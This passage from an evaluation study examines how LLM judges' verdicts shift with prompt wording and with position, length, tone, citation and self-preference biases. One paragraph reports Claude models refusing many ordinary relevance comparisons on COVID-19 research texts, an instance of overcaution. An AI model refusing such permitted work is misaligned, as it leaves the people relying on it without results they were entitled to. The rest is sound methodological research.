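$$\Delta\mathrm{JSS} = \mathrm{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \mathrm{JSS}_{\text{rep}}.$$

A negative value means that rewording costs more agreement than repetition does.

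Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, scored the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent) under different wordings of the prompt. One template begins "Rate the coherence of this text" and another asks "How coherent is the following text?" Changing the wording changed 52 of the 250 scores, an agreement of 0.792. Repeating the same prompt gave an agreement of 0.998, or about one changed score in 500, so chance explains almost none of the 52 changes. The difference in agreement is −0.206, with a 95% interval from −0.258 to −0.154. On the factual statements, Haiku changed 11 of 250 verdicts when the wording changed and none on repetition.

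How much the 52 changes matter depends on how the team uses the scores. Across the 25 judges, most disagreements on coherence were by a single point. If all 52 summaries dropped by one point, the mean would fall by 0.208 points, which is 0.052 on a 0-to-1 scale and just over the 0.05 limit in Li's monitor. If half rose by one point and half fell by one point, the mean would stay the same. A team that tracks the average may never notice the changes, but a team that discards every summary scoring below 4 would discard different summaries.

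### Why noise hides sensitivity

Subtracting repeat agreement removes the noise, but it can also make a sensitive judge look stable. To see why, consider one item, and let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that the judge returns label $k$ under wordings A and B. Two runs with wording A agree with probability $\sum p_k^2$, two runs with B agree with probability $\sum q_k^2$, and a run with each agrees with probability $\sum p_k q_k$. The expected difference is

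$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac12\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Big) = -\tfrac12\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2.$$

If a deterministic judge answers yes under wording A and no under wording B, the item contributes −1. If a noisy judge answers yes 60% of the time under A and 40% under B, its more likely verdict also changes with the wording, but the item contributes only −0.04 because the judge's verdicts vary almost as much between runs with the same wording.

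Inconsistency between repeated runs can hide the effect of rewording a prompt. In a pilot that Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded, one wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and the effect disappeared. When they ran Haiku inside an agent harness, which is software that sends the items in batches and does not expose the temperature setting, its agreement across wordings on coherence fell from 0.792 to 0.560, and its repeat agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684. The measured loss from rewording, which is the gap between the two, therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 even though the scores had become much less dependable. For this reason, they excluded the 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task that had repeat agreement below 0.90. Including them lowers the average loss on coherence from 0.181 to 0.158 but changes none of the overall conclusions.

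The formula also means that, apart from sampling error, the difference can't be positive and is zero only if the two wordings produce identical probabilities. Showing that it is below zero is therefore easy and not very informative. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead asked whether the average loss exceeds 0.02, the smallest loss they regard as important in practice. They disclose that they chose this number after seeing the first judge's results.

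| Task | Items | Verdict | Average loss | Above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 250 | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Truth of a statement | 250 | Yes or no | 0.057 | Yes |
| Better of two chatbot answers | 130 | A or B | 0.045 | Not established |
| More relevant of two passages | 250 | A or B | 0.034 | Not established |

The last column accounts for similarities between judges from the same company. Seven of the 25 judges are Qwen models from Alibaba, and models from one company share training data and methods, so seven Qwen results are weaker evidence than seven independent ones. All four tasks pass the threshold if the analysis treats every judge as independent, but only coherence and factual truth pass if it groups judges by company. An earlier version of the benchmark used three judges, all from one company, and Bellibatlu and colleagues have withdrawn the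 main conclusion they drew from it.

### A wider scale gives wording more room

Agreement falls three times as much for coherence as for factual truth, but most of the gap arises because coherence is scored on five points rather than two, which creates more borderline cases. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged scores 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average loss on coherence fell from 0.181 to 0.074, which is about 1.3 times the loss on factual truth. A different cutoff would have given a different figure.

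Yes-or-no rubrics produce steadier labels, but partly because they record less. If a rewording moves a judge from a strong yes to a weak one, a yes-or-no verdict stays the same, while a score out of five may drop. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn against taking this steadiness as a reason to trust yes-or-no judges more.

The loss also depends heavily on the model. The judges with adequate repeat agreement all received the same templates, but their loss on coherence ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. To tell whether a rewording is safe, a reviewer would therefore need to know which model will receive it. Even a general rule about models is hard to find. In the Qwen3 family, sensitivity did not fall steadily with size across the versions with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights on any of the tasks.

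The two templates in a JudgeSense pair may not mean quite the same thing. Nobody independent of the project has rated the forty pairs for equivalence, and the templates differ in reading difficulty and in where they place the text to be judged. A judge whose verdict changed because of a real difference in meaning would wrongly appear unstable. This is a fair criticism of JudgeSense as a measure of pure wording sensitivity, but it does little to support treating prompts as code. A reviewer would have to find the difference in meaning by reading, and an ordinary reader would see none between "rate the coherence of this text" and "how coherent is the following text?"

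### What the prompt leaves unsaid

None of the five coherence templates defines coherence or explains what separates a 3 from a 4. They label only the two ends of the scale. The reference scores are rounded averages of three experts' ratings, and the templates don't state the standard those experts used. The best of the 25 judges matched the reference score on 45.2% of summaries, while giving every summary a 4 would have matched it on 34.8%. On the relevance task, by contrast, all 25 judges passed the accuracy threshold that Bellibatlu and colleagues chose.

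So rewording matters most on the task with the vaguest instructions and the widest scale. The natural explanation is that the templates don't define the middle scores and leave them to the model's weights. A small change of wording can then change the score of a borderline summary. If that is right, a rubric that described each score would reduce the loss. JudgeSense can't confirm this, because its twenty templates are each a few short sentences with no detailed rubric. The HealthBench criteria are much more specific, but the judge there was too weak for them to settle the question either.

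A prompt may also leave out when the judge should decline to answer. The templates don't mention refusing, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of the requests to compare the relevance passages, which come from COVID-19 research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the same requests, and Haiku refused none. If a team's parser treats a refusal as a badly formatted reply, the team will look for a formatting problem, and the dropped items will be disproportionately sensitive ones.

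### Could the scoring method be to blame?

According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua and colleagues, 2025) argues that many studies of prompt sensitivity create the sensitivity they report by scoring answers too rigidly. For example, if the expected answer is "Paris", a model might reply "Paris" under one wording and "The capital is Paris" under another. A program that looks for an exact match marks the second reply wrong, though both are correct. Other studies compare the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed answer strings, which can shift with the wording even when the written answer would stay the same. Hua and colleagues found that results varied much less between prompt templates when an LLM judge replaced these methods.

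Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this concerns how to score a model under test, whereas they study the judge that does the scoring. A team that uses a judge to keep prompt wording from affecting a chatbot's scores still needs to know how sensitive the judge is to the wording of its own prompt.

The reply is sound, but a version of the objection also applies to judges. JudgeSense counts any output that the parser cannot read as a disagreement, so a wording that leads a judge to add extra text could be mistaken for one that changes its verdict. On coherence, no judge produced more than 0.8% unreadable outputs and most produced none, so formatting cannot account for a loss of 0.181. On relevance, several judges produced between 5% and 9% unreadable outputs and Claude Sonnet produced far more, so part of the much smaller loss on that task may well be an artifact of the kind Hua and colleagues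 describe.

### Editing the judge prompt on saved outputs

The JudgeSense templates are close paraphrases. In practice, people revise judge prompts more freely and still think of the changes as tidying up. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, which Zhu presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives an example. Zhu scored the same saved chatbot outputs with successive versions of a judge prompt. The chatbots had to answer in three sections, and an output that failed to do so counted as a hard break.

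In one comparison, ChatGPT judged the same eight saved Gemini outputs with three successive versions of the judge prompt. With the first, it marked all eight as hard breaks, and the mean total was 0 out of 10. With the second, it marked none as a hard break, and the mean was 8. With the third, the mean was 10. On a dashboard, the chatbot would have appeared to improve from 0 to 10.

Eight outputs are very few, and this is the most dramatic case in the study. All eight also moved together, which suggests that the first revision changed how strictly the judge applied the three-section rule, beyond any chance effects of phrasing. If so, someone who compared the two versions with that rule in mind might have predicted a rise, though hardly one from 0 to 8. Zhu set out to measure the effect of making the chatbots' own instructions less explicit. Under a fixed judge prompt, that lowered their mean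 total from 7.69 to 2.75, a smaller change than the judge-prompt revision produced on the eight files.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared two judge prompts on pairs of answers to ten questions, using two small OpenAI models as judges. One prompt begins by calling the model an impartial judge, and the other asks it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator. Each judge compared each pair 20 times with each prompt. The majority winner changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

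Because each result is a majority of 20 votes, random variation explains fewer of the changed winners than it would for single verdicts. In Yagubyan's main experiment, a majority of 20 votes matched the majority of 50 about 97% of the time, so noise alone should change perhaps one winner in 20. But Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality, for which the winner is easiest to change. The two prompts are also less alike than their opening lines suggest, since the second adds step-by-step instructions. A code reviewer would treat those as a real change, though Yagubyan calls the prompts semantically equivalent. The result is better evidence that a plausible revision can change winners than that rewording alone can.

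### From v1 to v2-strict

One of Li's two prompts, V2-strict, adds three rules intended to make scoring harsher. The table shows their effect on each criterion when the same model rescored the HelpSteer2 answers.

| Criterion | Change in mean (0–1 scale) | Answers with the same score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.152 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| Correctness | −0.120 | 55.1% | 0.88 |
| Coherence | −0.092 | 62.9% | 0.79 |
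| Complexity | −0.043 | 77.5% | 0.57 |
| Verbosity | +0.025 | 71.0% | 0.60 |

A competent reader could predict which way the mean score would move for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, where a high score plainly means a better answer. Complexity and verbosity are harder to predict because v1 is ambiguous about what a high score means. If the judge takes a high verbosity score to mean "too wordy", a stricter judge should give padded answers higher scores, and the mean should rise, as it did. The small rise may also be noise, but a reviewer who noticed the ambiguity would have had good reason not to predict a direction.

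The size is another matter. Consider only the rule about choosing the lower score when torn. Suppose a share $t$ of answers leaves the judge evenly split between two neighbouring scores, and that v1 gives each of the two half the time. The new rule then costs those answers half a point on average, and since one point is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the mean falls by

$$\frac{t}{2}\times 0.25 = \frac{t}{8}.$$

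Even if the judge placed every answer between two scores, helpfulness would fall by only 0.125. It actually fell by 0.152, so under these assumptions the other rules must also have contributed. The reader can do this algebra from the text, but the text doesn't give $t$, which depends on how often this model places these answers between two scores. The same is true of how many of v1's 4s the judge will no longer rate as flawless.

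Reviewers also can't tell from the prompt which criterion's scores will fall most. One might pick coherence, because chatbots rarely write incoherently and so many answers would start with a 4 and have room to drop. Another might pick helpfulness, because an exacting reader can always find something unhelpful. The prompt supports both arguments, although helpfulness was the criterion that fell most.

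The effect also depends on the material being judged. Li repeated the comparison on summaries of Reddit posts, using the same model and the same strict rules. Coherence, which is scored in both datasets, fell by 0.134, compared with 0.092 in the first dataset. The overall score fell by 0.230, and only 26.2% of the summaries kept the same overall score. Li suggests that summaries have more flaws to penalise. This makes sense in hindsight, but a reviewer reading a diff of the prompt would have had no reason to think about summaries in particular.

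More than half of the answers received a different helpfulness score under the strict prompt, but the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.90. The strict prompt mostly lowered the scores without changing the order of the answers much. Adopting v2-strict would therefore cause little disruption for a team that uses the judge to rank answers, but more for a team that compares the mean score with a fixed threshold.

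With pairwise judging, even the direction becomes hard to foresee. A strict judge should think less of both answers, and it isn't obvious which one will gain. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, offer a statistical model that helps to separate what a reader might guess from what they can't. If $p_{ijc}$ is the probability that judge $j$ prefers answer A of item $i$ under condition $c$, such as a stricter rubric, they write

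$$\log\frac{p_{ijc}}{1-p_{ijc}} = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \varepsilon_{ijc}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the preference that a panel of judges shares on the item, $a_j$ is how strongly judge $j$ follows it, and $b_j$ is that judge's general leaning towards A. The edit shifts all judges by $\delta_c$ and judge $j$ by a further $\kappa_{jc}$, and $\varepsilon_{ijc}$ is leftover noise. Someone with a good command of English and some experience of judges might guess the sign of $\delta_c$, but they would have to run judge $j$ to learn $\kappa_{jc}$. Ba and colleagues use the model to flag verdicts that need human review, including some unanimous ones that a change of conditions could easily overturn.

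Formal methods have not solved this problem either. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a benchmark by Razavi and colleagues (2025) in which existing techniques could not predict which prompts would make a model fail.

### What reading does catch

The first release of JudgeSense, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew after peer review, contained defects that a reader could have found without running anything. In the clearest case, a template for judging facts asked whether a response contained factual errors and told the judge to answer NO if it was accurate, while the other templates used YES. A judge that answered this template and another correctly about the same response therefore gave opposite labels, and the benchmark recorded a disagreement.

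The inverted template is an ordinary bug, like returning `true` for failure in one function and for success in another. Pairs that included it produced nearly the same rate of apparent disagreement in every judge, whereas real sensitivity to wording varies widely between models. If a prompt edit shifts several unrelated judges by the same amount, the team should therefore reread the prompt before blaming the models.

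Two more defects were visible in the files around the templates. The code always placed the correct answer first in pairwise items, so a judge that returned "A" every time looked perfect. The 75 items were also hardcoded, although the description presented them as coming from established benchmarks. Code review could reasonably have caught either defect, but it took outside reviewers to find them. One of them noticed the fixed order from the results, because almost every judge had returned "A" every time.

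The rebuilt version had subtler faults. One piece of code rotated through the template pairs while another alternated true and false statements. The two ran in step, so the choice of wording gave away the correct answer. Each piece looks harmless alone, but both are deterministic, so a patient reader who followed both could have worked out the consequence. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead found the fault by asking how well a method with no understanding could score, such as one that always chose the longer answer or exploited some regularity in the files.

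A reviewer can also spot a risk in a prompt without being able to tell how large it is. Two of the five relevance templates ask for A or B but don't insist on a single letter, so a reviewer might reasonably worry that a judge will add an explanation the parser cannot handle. With Claude Sonnet, the parser could not read 32.7% of replies in one group of prompts and 12.2% in the other, a difference that Bellibatlu and colleagues connect to the missing restriction. Mistral Medium produced no unreadable replies with the same templates.

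The current release automates the part of the review that depends only on the text. A program checks that both templates in a pair allow the same set of answers, that no answer has opposite meanings in the two templates, that each template names the criterion of its own task, and that the templates are not near-copies. A team could run similar checks on every edit to a judge prompt, at almost no cost and without calling a model. The release's checks would have rejected the inverted template, but all twenty current templates pass them, including the ones that changed Haiku's score for 52 of 250 summaries.

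## Judge biases that the prompt does not state

An LLM judge can consistently favour the first of two answers even if its prompt contains nothing about order or forbids this preference. An ordinary program would need a line of code to do the same, such as `score_first += 1`, and a reviewer would object to that line.

A judge can apply a criterion that its prompt does not state without being biased. If the stated criterion is helpfulness, a judge that marks down an insulting answer may be applying "helpful" as most people would. Position is the clearest case of bias, because no sensible rubric favors an answer for coming first. Whether it is a bias to favor answers for their length, tone or citations is more debatable.

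### Definitions and measurements

A judge shows position bias if it favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. It shows verbosity bias if it rewards or punishes an answer for its length, regardless of quality. It shows self-preference if it favours text that it or a related model wrote. It shows authority bias if it gives an answer more or less credit for citing a source, regardless of the source's quality. It shows a tone effect if its verdict changes when someone rewrites an answer in a different tone, such as an angry one, but keeps the content.

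Zheng and colleagues described position bias, verbosity bias and self-preference in 2023. Norman and colleagues cite later studies in which judges reversed between 25% and 50% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Other work from 2023 and 2024 found that judges rated long answers higher than people do and favored their own writing.

From the verdicts on each pair in both orders, Norman and colleagues compute

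$$\text{position bias} = \big|P(\text{first answer wins}) - 0.5\big|,$$

which is 0 for a judge with no overall leaning and 0.5 for one that always picks the same slot. They also report the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order.

A judge can have a high flip rate and no position bias. Suppose it never declares a tie, picks the first slot in both orders on a share $a$ of the pairs, and picks the second slot in both orders on a share $b$. Its flip rate is $a+b$, but its position bias is only $|a-b|/2$. With $a=b=0.1$, the winner changes with the order in one pair in five, and the position bias is zero. A low position bias therefore means that the errors balance out over many pairs, but a team that acts on single verdicts is still exposed to them.

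Some flips happen by chance. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract these. They use the items of CALM, a collection of bias tests from 2025 in which each question has a better and a worse answer. The judge receives the original prompt twice and then a version with one cue, such as swapped answers or an invented citation. If $C$ is the share of verdicts that survive a plain repetition and $R$ the share that survive the cue, the excess is

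$$E = C - R.$$

This is the subtraction that Bellibatlu and colleagues applied to rewording, with the sign reversed, and noise weakens it in the same way. Say that chance reverses a verdict with probability $r$ and the cue, independently, with probability $q$. If both happen, the verdict is back where it started, so it differs only when exactly one of them happens:

$$E = q(1-r) + (1-q)r - r = q(1-2r).$$

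If chance reverses 10 verdicts in 100 and the cue independently reverses 20, the measured excess is only 16, because 2 verdicts are reversed twice and end up unchanged. The measure also misses a cue that only increases the judge's confidence in the answer it already favoured. Lukassen and colleagues count the excess as a bias only when its entire 95% interval is above 5 in 100.

### Position bias in 2026

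Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from their 21 judges. On MT-Bench, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If there were no ties, a bias of 0.192 would mean that the answer in one position wins 69 times in 100.

Small, cheap models generally did worse, but neither the maker nor the release date reliably predicts how well a model does. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, far above the larger Gemini model. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 0.083, compared with 0.045 for GPT-4o, released in 2024. But Norman and colleagues had switched off built-in reasoning in GPT-5.4 and several other models, and GPT-5.4 might do better with it on.

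Position bias tends to be worse on harder items. On JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, the median flip rate was 0.17, compared with 0.09 on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 0.077 on MT-Bench to 0.253 on JudgeBench, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on the harder set. A team that measures position bias on easy examples may therefore get the wrong figure for the comparisons it cares about.

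Lukassen and colleagues compared judges across generations and found more encouraging results. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. Among five judges from 2026, it changed 1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3 each for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 6 each for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that position bias has almost disappeared from current LLM judges. That's fair for Gemini but slightly generous to Qwen and Haiku, whose intervals run up to 10 and 9, so a bias above the threshold of 5 remains possible. Both also reversed about 15% of their verdicts after a swap. They reverse about 9% even when nothing has changed, so the excess due to swapping is small.

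In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) calls position bias negligible in five somewhat older judges, with values of at most 0.04. One of the five is Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which Norman and colleagues measured 0.125. The results probably differ because Soumik showed the judges two identical answers and allowed ties. A judge that recognises that the answers are identical can call a tie, in which case the test doesn't show which position it would favour when two different answers are close in quality.

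### An instruction to ignore order and length

Every judge in the study by Lukassen and colleagues received CALM's instruction to weigh factors "such as" helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The instruction also tells the judge to avoid position biases, not to let order or length influence the result, and not to favour certain names. A reviewer worried about bias would probably approve this prompt.

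The table gives the excess, in verdicts changed per 100, for six of the cues. The last column covers eight typed decision models, explained below.

| Cue | Does the prompt forbid its use? | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | Five LLM judges of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | Yes | 37, 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | Yes | 10, 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
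| Padding on the better answer | Yes | 7, 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | No | 15, 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| Emotional tone | No | 17, 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | No | 7, 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 3.8 Flash received the same instruction to disregard order. GPT-3.5 Turbo largely failed to follow it, while order hardly affected Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the instruction isn't enough by itself. It is unknown whether the 2026 judges need it, because Lukassen and colleagues didn't test a prompt without it.

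The row on majorities gives some reason for doubt, because the prompt does not mention popularity, yet the 2026 judges resisted a claimed majority about as well as they resisted position bias. In one reply, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that popularity is not a measure of accuracy and chose the other answer. This is good behaviour, but a reader could not have predicted it from the prompt.

Length bias, by contrast, appeared in all five 2026 judges but in neither of the older ones. Although the prompt explicitly tells judges not to consider length, padding the better answer changed between 10 and 19 of every 100 verdicts from the 2026 judges. A team can measure the effect of such an instruction by deleting it and rerunning the test, though few would think to do this for a line that looks so obviously right.

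Typed decision models, a recent alternative to LLM judges, return a probability for each permitted answer in a single pass and write no text. Most are language models trained further for this purpose. Lukassen and colleagues gave eight of them the same instruction, without its requests for an explanation and a formatted verdict, and all eight showed position bias. Five leaned towards the second slot and three towards the first, so a reviewer couldn't have guessed the direction from the instruction.

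Two of the eight, Perplexity Decider and Clef, start from Qwen3.8-27B, which also served as an ordinary LLM judge in the study. A claimed majority changed 6 verdicts in 100 for Qwen, and 26 and 27 for the two models trained from it. The difference may come from the further training, the different request format, the missing explanation or the way the software reads out the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues can't separate these causes. They also found that three of the typed models always return the first option when the two probabilities are equal. This position rule appears in neither the prompt nor the documentation.

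A judge can also leave out a check that the task obviously requires. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models score answers to questions about pictures, then score them again with each picture replaced by a black rectangle. A judge that checks the answer against the picture should give a much lower score the second time. Their measure is 0 if the score does not fall and 1 if it falls to the minimum. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.912, but GPT-5.1 averaged only 0.192, which is like lowering a 9 out of 10 to about 7.5.

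### Why studies disagree about length

Norman and colleagues took natural pairs of chatbot answers and correlated the difference in length with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. In a sample of 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.02, so these values are indistinguishable from zero. The results suggest that verbosity bias is largely no longer a practical concern, at least under the single prompt the study used.

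Soumik tested five of the same models and found strong preferences in three. He took 50 answers and had a model expand each to nearly three times its length without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) |
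|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Both columns can be right. In natural pairs, the longer answer may be more thorough or more rambling, and these two cases can cancel out in a correlation. They can't in Soumik's pairs, where the extra length is only filler. On another 25 pairs, where the shorter answer was the complete one with its end cut off, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The judges can therefore recognise useful length, but Llama and the two Gemini models also reward filler.

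Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12, which Soumik reads as a preference for brevity, is weak evidence of one because it is a net difference of six pairs out of 50. The contrast between Claude and Llama is much better supported, and it means that the direction of verbosity bias depends on the model family.

Another reason for disagreement, according to Lukassen and colleagues, is which answer gets padded. Padding the worse answer can distort the verdict only if the judge rewards padding, and padding the better answer can do so only if the judge punishes it. CALM padded only the worse answer. On that test, GPT-6.1 Sol changed 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, which would make it look nearly immune to length. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer instead, it changed 19 in 100 beyond chance.

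The 2026 judges may well have followed the instruction about length and penalized the padded answers for repetition, which is a real fault in them. But concision isn't among the six factors in the prompt, so the judges would then be applying a seventh. The words "such as" permit extra factors, but nobody reading them could predict this one.

### Tone, citations and formatting

Emotional tone had the largest effect on most of the 2026 judges. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to school-level maths and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The judges' median accuracy fell from 97% to 30% when the better answer was rewritten, but hardly changed when the worse one was. Sad, angry and fearful versions reversed roughly three verdicts in four, and cheerful ones a little under half.

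Some of this may not be bias. One angry rewrite opens with a question about whether the answer has to be spelled out, and a human grader might mark that down too. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, and the better answers were better because they were clearer. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people grade the rewritten items, so nobody knows how many of these reversals a human grader would also make.

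When tone changed one judge's verdict on an item, it also changed another judge's verdict on the same item in about three cases out of four. A second judge from another company is therefore a poor safeguard against this effect.

Judges once gave extra credit for citations, and GPT-3.5 Turbo still does, but every later LLM judge in the study penalizes them. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised the median accuracy of the 2026 judges from 67% to 89%, and adding one to the better answer lowered it to 31%. The verdicts shifted away from whichever answer had the citation, so the higher accuracy in the first case does not reflect better judgement.

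The judges may be right to penalize these citations. One answer to a question about a bird's life attributes to Nelson Mandela, in a 1994 interview, a remark on what leaving the nest means for human independence. A test with genuine sources would show whether the judges penalize only invented references or references in general. Until such results exist, a team whose chatbot cites real documents has good reason to run the test itself.

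Formatting bias has had less attention. Soumik showed his five judges two versions of the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation that produces headings and bullet points. On his scale, where 0 means no preference, four judges favoured markdown by 0.40 to 0.76, and GPT-4o favoured it by 0.10. He varied which version came first, so position can't explain the result.

He also asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges with a strong preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people is a small sample, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to readability alone.

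### Self-preference

Self-preference is the hardest of these biases to measure. Soumik's score is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers its own family's answer minus the share in which it prefers the other:

$$b_{\text{self}} = P(\text{prefers own family}) - P(\text{prefers other family}).$$

A positive self-preference score may mean only that the judge's model family wrote the better answers. A judge that is also the strongest available model should prefer its own answers fairly often. Subtracting the rate at which people, or unrelated judges, prefer the same answers would isolate the bias.

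Recent evidence on self-preference is mixed. In Soumik's first 50 pairs, each with one answer by Gemini and one by Claude, preferences varied between judges and did not consistently follow the judge's own family. Those pairs can test self-preference only in Gemini and Claude judges, so Soumik added 100 pairs covering all the families. He acknowledges that the answers in such pairs may still differ in accuracy or completeness.

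He also cites 2026 work by Yang and colleagues, who found no strong link between a judge's capability and its self-preference. If that is right, using a more capable judge will not reliably remove the bias. Lee and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which judges favoured the output of models similar to themselves, so using a judge other than the model under test may not be enough to avoid bias either.

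A judge may favour its own writing because the text resembles what it would have produced, even when the prompt contains no names. An instruction not to favour certain names doesn't address this self-preference. Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of names by labelling the worse answer as the work of a strong current model and the better one as the work of an old, weak one, which measures trust in a model's reputation. A reviewer can confirm that the template removes the names, but would need to know which models wrote and judged the answers to suspect self-preference.

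### Repeatable and still biased

Teams often check a judge by running it twice and comparing the verdicts, but this can't detect bias. A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdicts both times, yet its position bias is 0.5, the maximum.

LLM judges can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. Norman and colleagues measured how consistently 16 judges repeated their own verdicts across runs. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score, 0.992, but also the worst position bias of the 21 judges tested for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and had a position bias of 0.125. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency-bias paradox, though it is a paradox only if one expects stable verdicts to be correct.

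Typed decision models show this even more clearly. Tev1 4B, a small one, repeated 100% of its verdicts to within rounding when given the same prompt again, but swapping the order of the answers changed 24% of them. Taking a majority vote over twenty runs of the same prompt would not correct an error caused by answer order, because each run would repeat it.

Repeatability helps with debugging, because a single changed verdict is then evidence of a cause other than chance. But a high repeatability score can make it look as if someone has checked the judge's reasoning.

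Low confidence is a better warning that a verdict will flip, but only for some cues. Lukassen and colleagues sorted the typed models' verdicts by probability. For most cues, 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. However, a tone on the better answer flipped about half of the verdicts above 0.9. In the tests of position, tone, claimed majorities and citations on the worse answer, the typical typed model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts. These shifts matter wherever software uses the probability itself, for instance as a training reward.

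### Judging both orders

The dependable repair for position bias lies in the code around the model. The software sends each pair twice, once in each order, and combines the results. With a typed decision model, it can average the probabilities. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the model gives to an answer when that answer comes first, and $p_2$ the probability when the same answer comes second. The combined value is

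$$\bar p = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}.$$

The software gets the same two numbers and the same average whichever order it starts with. A reviewer can establish this by reading the code, without knowing anything about the weights, and it stays true if the provider replaces the model. Instructing the judge to "avoid any position biases" does not guarantee that the order won't affect the result.

Averaging two calls per comparison doubles the cost. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid, a thousand comparisons with Claude Sonnet 5.5 would rise from about $7.30 to $14.60. The typical typed model was 37 times cheaper than the typical 2026 LLM judge, so even with two calls it would cost about an eighteenth as much as the judge with one. Averaging changed the accuracy of the eight typed models by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points, and only the largest gain was clearly greater than chance would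 explain.

When an LLM judge writes only "A" or "B", the software has no probabilities to average, so it usually keeps the verdict if the judge picks the same answer in both orders and records a tie if it doesn't. Soumik tested this rule on MT-Bench, where human graders often declared ties, and on LLMBar, a set of adversarial pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. The figures are percentages of agreement with the reference label.

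| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

Judging both orders helped a little on MT-Bench but lowered agreement for every judge on LLMBar. The losses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

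Simple arithmetic explains the pattern. Suppose the two orders produce opposite winners on a share $d$ of the pairs, and that humans called a fraction $t$ of those pairs ties. On the pairs with a human winner, one of the two orders must be right, so a single order gets half of them on average. The tie rule gets all the human ties and none of the others. The change in agreement is therefore

$$d\left(t - \frac{1-t}{2}\right) = \frac{d\,(3t-1)}{2}.$$

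The tie rule raises agreement only if more than a third of the disputed pairs are real ties. LLMBar has no ties, so agreement should fall by half the share of disputed pairs, or $d/2$, and GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points implies that it contradicted itself on about 22 pairs in 100. Agreement fell because the rule replaced verdicts that were right half the time with a label that was never right on this dataset, not because the judge got worse at telling good answers from bad. A team that must have a winner can send disputed pairs to a person or another judge instead.

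A better prompt can reduce disputes. Soumik judged each pair in both orders, using a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. For Claude Sonnet 4 on MT-Bench, ties fell from 32.8% to 12.5% of pairs, and agreement with humans rose to 69.5%. The same combination lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar to 53.5%, so the prompt's benefit again depends on the model and the data.

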